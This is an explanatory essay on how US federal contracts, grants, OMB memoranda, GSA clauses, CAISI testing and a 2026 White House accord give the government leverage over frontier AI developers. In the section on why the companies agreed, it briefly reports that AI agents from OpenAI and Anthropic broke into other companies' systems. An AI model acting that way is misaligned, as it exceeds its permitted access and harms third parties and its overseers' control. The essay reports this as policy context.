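# Federal contracts and funding as leverage over frontier AI developers

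## How federal contracts and grants set conditions on AI developers

The United States government can attach conditions to the money it spends on buying advanced AI models, hosting them on its own networks and funding research on them, though it has no general power to license them. A condition is a promise that a firm must make to receive a federal contract, grant or subsidy. It binds only the firms that take the money, whereas a statute on AI safety would cover developers whether or not they agreed to it. A firm that finds the terms too burdensome can sell to other customers.

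A condition's force therefore depends on how much the firm wants federal business. Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, train the most capable general-purpose models. Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, observed in June in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the major frontier developers were already federal suppliers and all wanted more government business. Tillipman added that contractors lobby and litigate over terms but rarely give up the government as a customer.

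### From a presidential order to a signed promise

Most conditions originate well outside any contract. A hypothetical clause helps show how they end up in one: "The Contractor shall notify the agency in writing within ten days of any change to the model that weakens its safeguards." No agency uses this exact wording, but two real clauses are similar.

The process usually begins with an executive order, in which the president directs the agencies. If the president ordered them to find out when the models they use have changed, developers would not yet have to report anything, because the order applies only to officials. The actual precedent is Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It directs each agency head to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in every new federal contract for a large language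 model, the kind of AI system that answers prompts in ordinary language (Federal Register, 2025).

Next, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on how to buy and use AI, issues a memorandum that turns the president's order into requirements with deadlines. For the 2025 order, OMB's director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) in December of that year. The memorandum gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. In the invented case, OMB would decide which contracts need the reporting clause and by when.

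OMB memoranda bind agencies, even when OMB calls them guidance, but they do not bind AI developers or other companies. *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, makes this point about two April 2025 memoranda and concludes that the government would have to change its acquisition rules before any AI-specific directive could bind contractors.

The main body of those rules is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal buying. Agencies add their own supplements, including the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR), which belongs to the government's main civilian purchasing agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). Amending the FAR or the GSAR normally means publishing a proposal and taking public comment, which is slow. An agency can act faster through a class deviation, an authorised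 departure from the rules for a whole class of contracts. GSA makes the change as a deviation first and holds the formal rulemaking afterwards, according to an internal memorandum by its senior procurement executive, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026). GSA staff may use the new wording at once, and the deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation.

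GSA used a deviation to issue its own clause on large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, which took effect on October 19, 2026. Industry can still have warning of a deviation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had already taken two rounds of comment on drafts and had changed the text in response.

An agency can also add terms to its contracts without waiting for a change to the FAR, as the Department of Energy did in May 2026. Its procurement chiefs sent their contracting officers a letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), instructing them to insert an attached clause in contracts for AI services. This qualifies the view of the Perkins Coie lawyers. A rule makes a term uniform across many contracts, but a single supplier is bound as soon as it signs a contract with the term in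 it.

A developer becomes bound to report when it signs a contract containing the reporting clause. A contracting officer, the official who can commit the government, puts the clause into a solicitation, or invitation to bid, and the firm that wins must report within ten days. The officer might instead make reporting a factor in scoring the bids. A firm could then decline to report and still compete, but with a lower chance of winning. If a contract is already running, the government has to ask the developer to agree to the clause. Under the GSA rules that Koses issued, an officer may add a new clause to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", which means giving the supplier something in return.

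Under the Energy Department's clause, a supplier that breaks the promise first gets time to fix the breach. If it fails, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the supplier's performance history or end the contract. Vought also told agencies to label the required terms as material to eligibility and payment. The label supports termination for default. It also matters under the False Claims Act, because a contractor that knowingly bills the government while concealing its breach of a material term can owe three times the government's loss.

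The two real clauses that resemble the invented one set different deadlines for reporting changes to a model. The Energy Department asks for written notice before a material change that is reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of a model's outputs. GSA allows seven calendar days to report a change that materially weakens safeguards, increases bias or degrades performance.

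The firm that signs the contract is often not the firm that trained the model. For example, a software integrator may sell the agency a document-analysis service that runs on a frontier developer's model. The integrator has promised to report changes to the model, but it may never hear about them. A flow-down clause solves this by requiring a contractor to impose the same term on its own subcontractors and suppliers. The developer must then notify the integrator, which must notify the agency.

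The wording of a clause determines which subcontractors it reaches. The Energy Department's clause reaches subcontractors at every tier. The law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that GSA's clause reaches subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model processing government data under the contract. Even where a clause does not require contractors to pass its terms on to suppliers, Tillipman expects them to do so. Contractors certify compliance to the government, and a supplier's failure could make that certification false. Each supplier must still agree to the terms. If a developer refuses, the integrator must find another model or give up the work.

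Military and intelligence systems are largely outside this chain. Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025), in *OMB issues first Trump 2.0-era requirements for federal agency AI procurement, use*, noted that the April 2025 memoranda exempt AI that forms part of a national security system, as does Vought's later memorandum. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) writes its own instructions, which can reach contracts in very few steps. In January 2026, Defense One (2026) reported, the Pentagon adopted a strategy that gave its research chief 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, whatever the supplier's usage policy says.

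### The channels the money runs through

A clause reaches a developer through some particular deal, and the government makes several kinds. Each allocates rights differently between buyer and seller.

Agencies most often buy AI through contracts for commercial products under FAR Part 12. They buy something already on sale to the public and generally accept the seller's customary terms. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, also by Tillipman, the government can ask for more than ordinary customers get, but the seller has to agree and may want payment in return.

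GSA also runs a catalogue called the Multiple Award Schedule. It negotiates a master contract with each vendor, and other agencies place orders under that contract on the terms GSA negotiated. A single change to the master contracts can therefore affect many orders. GSA planned to add its language-model clause to the master contracts through an update scheduled for November 6, 2026.

Alongside the schedules, GSA negotiates OneGov deals, which are government-wide discounts from software makers. The sellers include frontier developers and other firms. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, October 2026) describes an agreement under which a Maryland firm offers reduced prices on licences and pilot projects until September 30, 2028.

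The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements for new technology. They are flexible agreements that cover research, prototypes and some production. Most of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) does not apply to them, so the two sides negotiate nearly every term. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceX's AI business).

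Many agencies never deal with the developer because they get a model from a cloud host or a reseller, or as an added feature of office software they already license. Vought acknowledged in the December memorandum that what an agency can learn about such a model, or get changed in it, depends on the developer's willingness to work through the distributor.

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency uses a contract when it mainly wants goods or services for itself and a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose. The recipient of a research grant accepts the terms of the award along with the funds, and those terms can cover matters such as publication, data sharing or the security of the research.

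A subsidy is a cash award, cheap loan or tax credit that pays a firm to do something the government wants done in the economy at large. The best-known recent case in computing is the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds semiconductor factories in the United States. Firms that took its awards had to agree not to expand chip manufacturing significantly in China for ten years, with some exceptions for older technology.

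### What a condition can aim at

The channel determines only how a developer makes a promise. The promise itself can cover a range of subjects, as different versions of the invented reporting clause can show.

A condition may be meant to protect the quality of what the government receives. Rewritten for this purpose, the clause would require the supplier to keep the agency's copy of the model as accurate and as well guarded after an update as before it. Any large buyer makes such demands. The 2025 executive order claims only this kind of buyer's authority. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a line from the order saying that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace" while refusing to buy models it considers untruthful.

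A condition may instead govern the firm's conduct under the contract. The reporting clause in its original form does this, since it requires the firm to report to the customer about the model that customer uses. Other examples are promises to keep an agency's data out of commercial training runs and "any lawful use" terms, in which the firm promises not to restrict the customer's lawful uses.

The most ambitious conditions apply to everything a firm does, not just the work the government pays for. A developer would have to report every significant change to any model it trains, including models it sells only to private customers and models it has not released. The ten-year promise about factories in China is similar because it restricts plants that the subsidy did not fund. AI policy has begun to move in this direction. Tillipman cites a national security memorandum of 2026, NSPM-11, which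 directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts in which such a firm is only a subcontractor. Tillipman also cites the certification about diversity programmes that the administration has demanded of contractors since 2025, which has led to lawsuits over what the government may require as a condition of doing business with it.

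A condition can change conduct that it doesn't cover. A developer that promises accuracy to one agency may decide that running a separate government version costs too much, and so improve the model for everyone. But the developer has promised its private customers nothing and can reverse the change if the costs change. If the government wants a firm to behave in a certain way towards the public, or while training a model that nobody has bought yet, it has to obtain a promise about the firm's conduct everywhere. Such promises are the most open to legal challenge because they have the least to do with what the government is buying.

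### Three views of the leverage

Some observers think federal buying power can replace much of the regulation that Congress has not passed, because the largest customers' terms can become de facto rules well beyond the original contracts, a point Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) makes about the Pentagon. Others think contracts cannot replace public law. Tillipman (2026) argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that contracts bind only the parties who signed them and lack the public deliberation and durability of a statute. The Pentagon's leadership worries instead that private suppliers might dictate terms to the state, and holds that the government should use its position as a buyer to secure every lawful use of the models it pays for.

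## The case that federal buying power can stand in for regulation

The argument that procurement can stand in for regulation starts from the government's position as a customer. The government is the largest buyer, writes the rules of the purchase, and decides who may sell to it. Tillipman points out that no ordinary customer holds all these roles. With these powers, the government can manage without a licensing statute because it can write whatever it wants from a developer into the terms of sale.

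Agencies would also have good reason to rely on one central assessment of the models they buy, and Tillipman expects them to do so. Most lack the experts, test environments and classified threat information to judge whether a new model is skilled enough at hacking to need special handling. No agency wants to have picked a model that later causes a major cyber incident. A developer that has gone through the assessment would therefore have a credential that counts in procurement, even where no solicitation requires it.

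The terms could also spread beyond federal contracts, because integrators pass them on to developers and a developer may prefer to maintain one product for all its customers. On this reasoning, the government could set a standard without a vote in Congress, check compliance and stop buying from developers that fall short.

Tillipman describes this power without recommending it, and called regulation by contract flexible but "profoundly inadequate" in an earlier essay. Whitford (2026) wrote in May, in *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight*, that the administration was, for now, using federal contracts as its way of influencing frontier developers.

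### Three routes from a preference to a mandate

A government preference binds no company until an agency attaches a consequence to it. Tillipman sets out three ways this can happen.

Congress can pass a purchasing statute, which tells agencies what they may buy but leaves firms free to sell what they like to everyone else. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy information technology that people with disabilities can use. No equivalent law covers frontier models, and Tillipman thinks Congress may never pass one.

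The executive branch can act formally on its own, through a chain of presidential orders, OMB memoranda, acquisition rules and class deviations. The Energy Department's clause on unbiased AI came about this way. The same process could impose a very different requirement, such as having agencies buy only from developers that submit their models to federal testing before release.

An agency can also regulate informally, one purchase at a time. It might list participation in federal testing among the criteria for judging bids. Before any award, a contracting officer must decide whether the bidder is "responsible", which roughly means fit and able to perform the contract. The officer could count participation as evidence of sound security. A prime contractor could also require participation from the developer whose model it resells. Informal regulation needs no statute, rule or government-wide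 clause, but it is the hardest kind for outsiders to follow because the terms are scattered across thousands of solicitations.

### Floors and scoring advantages

An agency can include a requirement in a contract competition as a floor, which a bidder must meet to win, or as a scoring advantage, which leaves every bidder eligible but gives a better rating to those that do what the agency prefers. Tillipman argues that a scoring advantage is often more powerful than a floor at first, because firms respond to it before anyone has announced a mandate.

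In a hypothetical competition, two developers with equally good models have an even chance of winning a contract worth $50 million in profit. The agency then offers extra credit for taking part in federal testing, enough to shift the odds to 60-40 if only one firm takes part. Taking part costs $2 million. Whatever its rival does, a firm that takes part raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points, which is worth $5 million on average. Both firms therefore take part, even though the agency doesn't require it. Their odds return to 50-50, each has spent $2 million, and neither can stop without giving the other an edge.

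By that stage, every serious bidder already meets the minimum standard, so the agency can make it compulsory without excluding anyone it wanted to hire.

A scoring preference works only if the bidders are close enough for a few points to matter and the contract is valuable enough to cover the cost of earning them. If only one developer can supply what the agency needs, the preference gives that developer no reason to change. A developer that does not bid loses nothing by ignoring it.

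### Accessibility, cloud security and defence cybersecurity

Tillipman relies on earlier purchasing requirements to show that this kind of hardening really happens. Their histories differ a good deal.

Congress first enacted Section 508 in 1986 without an effective way to enforce it. It rewrote the section in 1998, a federal board published technical accessibility standards at the end of 2000, and from June 2001 agencies had to buy technology that met them. Vendors had to document how far their products conformed, and other public bodies and large companies began to ask for the same documents. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into their ordinary products than to maintain a separate federal line.

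Section 508 is the best precedent for the idea that purchasing rules can change what private customers get. But Tillipman does not measure the effect, and other disability law, including the Americans with Disabilities Act, pushed vendors in the same direction. Industry had the most influence over how compliance is shown. Vendors write their own conformance reports, using a template that a technology trade association developed with the government. The statute also excuses an agency when compliance would be an undue burden.

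The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which vets the security of cloud services, began as executive policy in an OMB memorandum of December 2011. Agencies had until June 2014 to bring their existing cloud services into line. Tillipman says the program quickly became the practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 through the FedRAMP Authorization Act (Green and Hahm 2026, *Agentic AI in Government Innovation*). FedRAMP thus worked much like a mandate for about eight years without a statute of its own, which is good evidence for Tillipman's claim about formal executive action.

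FedRAMP did less for private customers. Amazon and Microsoft built separate clouds for government work, although some of their ordinary services also hold FedRAMP authorisation. A company that rents computing power from either does not automatically get the security a federal agency gets. Cloud vendors won their main concession in the 2022 Act, which requires agencies to presume that a security assessment is adequate once FedRAMP has accepted it. This spares vendors from repeating the review for each agency.

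The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) took far longer. It checks whether defence contractors protect the sensitive government information they hold, and Tillipman traces it to a 2010 executive order on handling such information. The Pentagon announced it in 2019 and published a first version in early 2020, which had five levels and relied heavily on outside assessors. Contractors objected to the cost, and in November 2021 the Pentagon cut the levels to three and let many firms assess themselves. The requirement began to appear in new contracts only in November 2025, six years after the announcement and fifteen after the executive order.

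CMMC probably changed little for private customers, because it certifies a contractor's own networks, not the products it sells. It also exempts contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products. A similar exemption in an AI rule could leave out many federal AI purchases, since agencies usually buy models as commercial products.

These histories support Tillipman's claim that purchasing requirements can bind suppliers before Congress acts. But even FedRAMP, the quickest of them, took two and a half years to reach its first compliance deadline, while frontier developers release new models every few months. None of these rules affected whether a firm could release a product to the public, but testing a frontier model before release could. Unlike with FedRAMP, the model that officials test may also be the one the public later uses, in which case fixing a flaw found in testing would fix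 it for everyone.

### Federal testing of frontier models

The government began testing frontier models by agreement; no order or contract clause required it. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office, evaluate their models before and after release. That office is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On May 5, 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined. It had also renegotiated the original agreements to match the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

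In March 2026 CAISI agreed to support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where agencies test and adopt AI models. CAISI's results can now inform what agencies buy, but OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted testing well before then.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The legal publisher Mondaq described it as a notable departure for an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. The order created a category of "covered frontier models", which officials identify with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models belong in it. A developer may ask for a decision on its model and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer may also help choose those partners,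 whose early access should help them protect critical infrastructure.

The law firm Spencer Fane quotes the order's disclaimer of any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Tillipman attributes this wording to a dispute over an earlier draft. The White House had planned to sign that draft in front of technology executives but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Critics said publicly that the draft would slow American developers in the race with China, and they worried that a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The president signed the order twelve days later, with the access window cut from 90 days to 30.

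Despite the disclaimer, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), from the law firm Skadden, advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the window.

The order also directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help federal agencies, state and local authorities and infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Tillipman sees this as the start of a federal distribution channel for such models. This part of the argument is still a forecast, since Tillipman describes how agencies could reward participation in the review but cites no solicitation that already does.

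Officials had until August 1 to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they met the deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House on August 4 to review it. 高 (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the companies were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. Officials told them that the testing would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for now.

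CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret in September. That month, more than two dozen groups, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish it. In their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential but warned that sharing the framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench those companies at the expense of smaller and open-source labs.

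This secrecy weakens the case for using federal purchasing as a substitute for regulation. Developers who have not read a standard cannot prepare for it. The NSA director can designate a model whether or not its developer asks, and the order gives the developer no enforceable right to see the assessment. A losing bidder could challenge a solicitation's visible terms but might not be able to challenge the classified benchmark behind them.

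A week after the order's signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing on its assessments while they implemented the order. Tillipman would prefer CAISI to publish common test methods and accredit outside assessors, with the NSA supplying classified threat details in a confidential annex. Developers and courts could then see what a designation meant, and the test questions could stay secret.

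### The September accord and the December deadlines

The companies' next promises went beyond testing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls worked, and a board committee to evaluate the audit reports. The companies also promised to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems or otherwise gaining access in unintended ways (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

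Trump called the accord "morally binding". Before its release, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). The one-page text contained no penalties or timetable.

The timetable came on December 3, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should monitor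 the alignment of models (whether they behave as their developers intend) in critical areas.

These dates make the promises easier to check, since outsiders can ask in January whether each company has an auditor. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing an engagement letter, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The pledges also remain voluntary.

Such promises also have a precedent. Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023) records that seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, including security testing done partly by independent experts. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in both rounds.

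### Why the companies agreed

The list of signers does not fit well with the idea that the wish for federal sales explains the accord, because the companies with the most federal business at stake should then have been the keenest to sign. Microsoft and Amazon are among the government's main cloud suppliers. Neither signed, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia did sign, although it mainly sells chips, and so did Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. The comparison is rough, because Microsoft and Amazon may have had other reasons to hold back, and Microsoft had accepted CAISI testing only a few months earlier.

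Buying power better explains the response to the June order. OpenAI said within days that it would give the government early access to its covered models, and Anthropic called the order an important step. Tillipman attributes this partly to the companies' interest in federal business, but also gives other reasons a company might agree.

One motive is to head off legislation, since a voluntary scheme that works weakens the case for a compulsory one. Pressure for a law was strong by September. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said it would be good to slow AI development. The idea for the accord came from a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark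 Zuckerberg, and Speaker Johnson, who has great influence over which bills reach a vote.

The signers cannot all have shared this motive, though. As 高 reported in August, Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and was willing to let the government block deployment of high-risk models. OpenAI wanted a single federal standard to replace state laws. Google proposed voluntary audits, which an independent body would verify under federal supervision. The accord also states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, which would be an odd concession if its only purpose were to prevent a law.

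There is more direct evidence that companies wanted to shape the terms. Zuckerberg drafted the accord and circulated it, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped gather support. The access window in the June order shrank after industry objected. The testing framework left out open-weight models, which Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had campaigned to protect, though their campaign may not have been the reason. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking or had previously promised some of the accord's steps. A company's signature is weak evidence that anyone had leverage over it if the company helped write the promise and was already keeping part of it.

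Fear may also have played a part. In February 2026, after a contract dispute, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Tillipman argues that the other developers saw what defiance could lead to. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the CAISI agreements about two months later. The timing fits, but fear of similar treatment cannot explain the 2023 pledges or the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2024.

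Developers also had export controls to fear, besides the loss of contracts. In mid-June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to withdraw its two leading models, according to 高. Later that month OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners, whom officials approved one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told 高 that the White House was running a "soft compliance" system. She thinks companies cannot refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. Export controls can hurt a developer that has never sold to an agency, so a company that cooperates because it fears them is not responding to federal buying power.

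On this evidence, buying power helped to secure cooperation with the June order but was probably a minor reason for the accord. Later events could clarify the companies' motives. If developers submit only the models they hope to sell to agencies and withhold comparable models meant for private customers, they are more likely to be cooperating to win sales. If Congress drops its frontier AI bills and the audits then lapse, the companies probably signed to avoid legislation. If companies are cooperating because they fear the Pentagon will exclude them as suppliers, a final court ruling that limits its power to do so should make them more willing to refuse. An audit that led a company to delay a profitable release would be evidence against the signers having written themselves easy terms.

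The clearest test of buying power would be to change the bidding rules while the other pressures stayed the same. An agency could give extra credit in a large competition to companies that had joined the accord and published an audit. If Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign after an invitation to the White House, then signed, the prospect of a contract would have persuaded them.

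## The case that contracts cannot do the work of public law

Critics of governance by contract accept that procurement gives the government power over developers. They object that this power produces private bargains, which the public cannot rely on as it relies on law. Tillipman made this case in the March 2026 essay on military AI. The essay draws on the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI, but most of it applies to any agency that uses an agreement with one company to settle a public question, such as when officials may use a model to watch people.

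Such an agreement binds only one developer. Even if an agency accepts that developer's limit on surveillance, competitors can still offer the agency a model without it, so a developer that insists on the limit may lose the sale. Outsiders often can't read the terms. OpenAI published only extracts from its Pentagon agreement and did not identify the type of contract. Tillipman argues that outsiders need both the full text and the contract type to judge whether the limits are enforceable.

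A new administration can also change the terms without a vote in Congress, which repealing a statute would require. President Biden's OMB issued a memorandum telling agencies to require documentation from the suppliers of some AI systems. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with one concerned mainly with privacy, government data and American-made AI, according to *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, in Notice & Comment. A signed contract may outlast the memorandum behind it, though the government can generally end a contract for its own convenience.

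Courts rarely let people who aren't party to a federal contract sue to enforce it. Someone whose messages an agency feeds into a model therefore usually can't use the agency's contract with the developer for protection. That person can still invoke the Fourth Amendment or a surveillance statute, but those are public law and apply with or without a contract.

Finally, Tillipman argues that enforcement depends in practice on technical controls, such as filters that block forbidden requests. A supplier may lose those controls once its model runs inside a government system or another company's product.

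Other critics worry about who makes the decisions. An essay on Lawfare, a site about national security law, predicts that procurement will gradually displace more democratically accountable ways of making policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its coalition partners objected to a draft of GSA's language-model clause. The draft let the government use its own benchmarks to judge whether a model was "unbiased", a standard the draft did not define. The coalition warned that an administration could use that discretion to pressure developers to change their models for political reasons.

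These objections apply less to terms that protect the agency itself. When an agency requires a model to be accurate and keep its data private, the agency is harmed by a breach and has the right to complain. The critics' case is strongest for terms meant to protect people outside the contract, especially when the government itself might break those terms.

### One restriction in four kinds of sale

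Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids customers to compile files on people who are not under investigation, and an agency uses its model to build a file on everyone who attended a protest. How the agency bought the model determines who can hold it to the policy.

If the agency bought directly from the developer under FAR Part 12, the developer's usage policy is the default starting point for the contract, as Tillipman explained in Washington Technology. The developer can therefore enforce the restriction itself. It files a claim with the contracting officer under the Contract Disputes Act, which governs most disputes between agencies and contractors, and it can appeal the officer's decision. It must usually keep supplying the model while the dispute is pending.

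Courts normally award money, which is a poor remedy for this kind of breach. The agency has paid its bills, so the developer might struggle to prove any loss beyond the price of a broader licence. A ruling could also come years after the agency built the files.

An agency that orders through GSA's schedule generally can't override the usage policy if it is in GSA's master contract, and has little authority to restore a restriction that GSA bargained away. An agency that gets the model as an upgrade to office software has similarly little control, because changing the AI terms means renegotiating the whole licence.

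In an other transaction agreement, a restriction and any procedure for enforcing it exist only if the parties write them in. According to the Pentagon's guide, the Contract Disputes Act does not cover these agreements, though the parties may copy its procedures. A developer that the Pentagon badly wants could use this freedom to get more than an ordinary contract offers, such as a right to suspend service as soon as it finds a breach. A developer with less bargaining power could end up with a restriction and no way to enforce it.

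A sale through a reseller can leave the developer with no claim against the agency. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, obtained software from Avue Technologies through the reseller Carahsoft. After reviewing the FDA's use of its account, Avue accused the agency of violating Avue's user terms and intellectual property rights. According to the law firm Wiley's *CAFC Releases Decision Addressing CBCA's Jurisdiction over Software Developers*, the FDA's contracting officer replied that the agency's contract was with Carahsoft, so only Carahsoft could bring a claim.

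Avue appealed to the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals without Carahsoft's sponsorship and lost. A federal appeals court sent the case back in 2024, but the board dismissed it again. Whitcomb Law's *Avue v. HHS* attributes the result to a lack of privity (a direct contractual relationship between the two sides). In the protest example, the reseller would therefore have to bring the claim itself or sponsor the developer's. A reseller whose business is selling many firms' products to agencies may not want to sue an agency over one firm's usage policy.

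When a developer's model is embedded in a prime contractor's platform, as Anthropic's Claude is in Palantir's Maven Smart System, the agency's contract is with the prime. The developer's usage policy may appear only in a commercial agreement between the prime and the developer. If that agreement obliges the prime to control what its customers do, the developer can sue the prime for failing to do so, but it can't sue the agency under that agreement. The prime can enforce the restriction against the agency only if its own government contract contains the same restriction.

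The government can pass its conditions down the supply chain more easily than a developer can pass restrictions up it, because each buyer can refuse to purchase unless its supplier accepts the conditions. For a developer's restriction to reach the government, each seller must persuade its customer to accept it.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can avoid much of this difficulty. It can screen requests, refuse to build the protest files and update its filters when users find a way around them. These controls work immediately and in any of the four kinds of sale, which is why Tillipman thinks technical controls may be the most meaningful protection available. OpenAI relies on them in its Pentagon agreement, which it says is limited to the cloud.

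But if the model runs on an agency's closed network or a prime contractor's equipment, the developer may not be able to see the requests or change the filters. It can still withdraw the model, but by then the agency has already built the files. Even when a filter works, the public has no right to its protection. The developer can loosen it to please a customer, and a contract that permits every lawful use may give the customer grounds to demand that.

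### What agencies can check

The government's rights against a supplier are of little use if officials can't tell when the supplier has broken a promise. The best evidence on whether they can tell comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO-26-107859, April 2026) examined 13 purchases in depth: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA.

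The auditors analysed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who ran the purchases. They also spoke to officials at the Commerce Department. To identify the main difficulties, they took the problems that most of the five agencies raised, grouped them into six areas, and confirmed that all five agencies faced each one. The areas were:

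- access to technical experts
- rights over data and intellectual property
- slow purchasing methods
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing
- cost

GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot show how common a problem is across the government. Many, such as seizure-detection software and face matching at airports, were also far from frontier AI. The difficulties officials described would probably be greater with a general-purpose model, which can do many more things that a buyer might need to test.

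The contract terms an agency accepts before work begins can leave it unable to check the supplier later. The Pentagon first funded Maven, which analyses imagery to identify possible targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the contracts had not specified them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, since a new contract would have missed its deadlines. The existing terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

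Officials at all five agencies reported too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. Without them, an agency can struggle even to choose a supplier. The VA team buying software to help assess benefits claims told GAO it had trouble working out how to compare bids. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a shortage of data scientists and security experts delayed a purchase of software for detecting unusual network activity.

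The Pentagon may find such expertise harder to keep. In *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, Tillipman notes that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce. Tillipman argues that the strategy gives the remaining contracting officers more to judge but no method for evaluating compliance.

An agency without its own testers can rely on the developer's results, though the developer has an interest in the outcome. It can pay an outside evaluator, as the Army does in Project Linchpin, a program for shared AI infrastructure. It can also use central testing by CAISI or GSA. GSA repeatedly runs leading models through a set of performance tests for its USAi platform. GSA officials told GAO that they need such tests to judge whether a new version justifies its price, which is often much higher.

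A central test can measure how a model performs in general, but an agency also has to know how the model performs on the agency's own work. OMB advises agencies to use test data that resemble the data the system will process in practice and that the vendor cannot see. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent body of CAISI, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because the systems vary so much.

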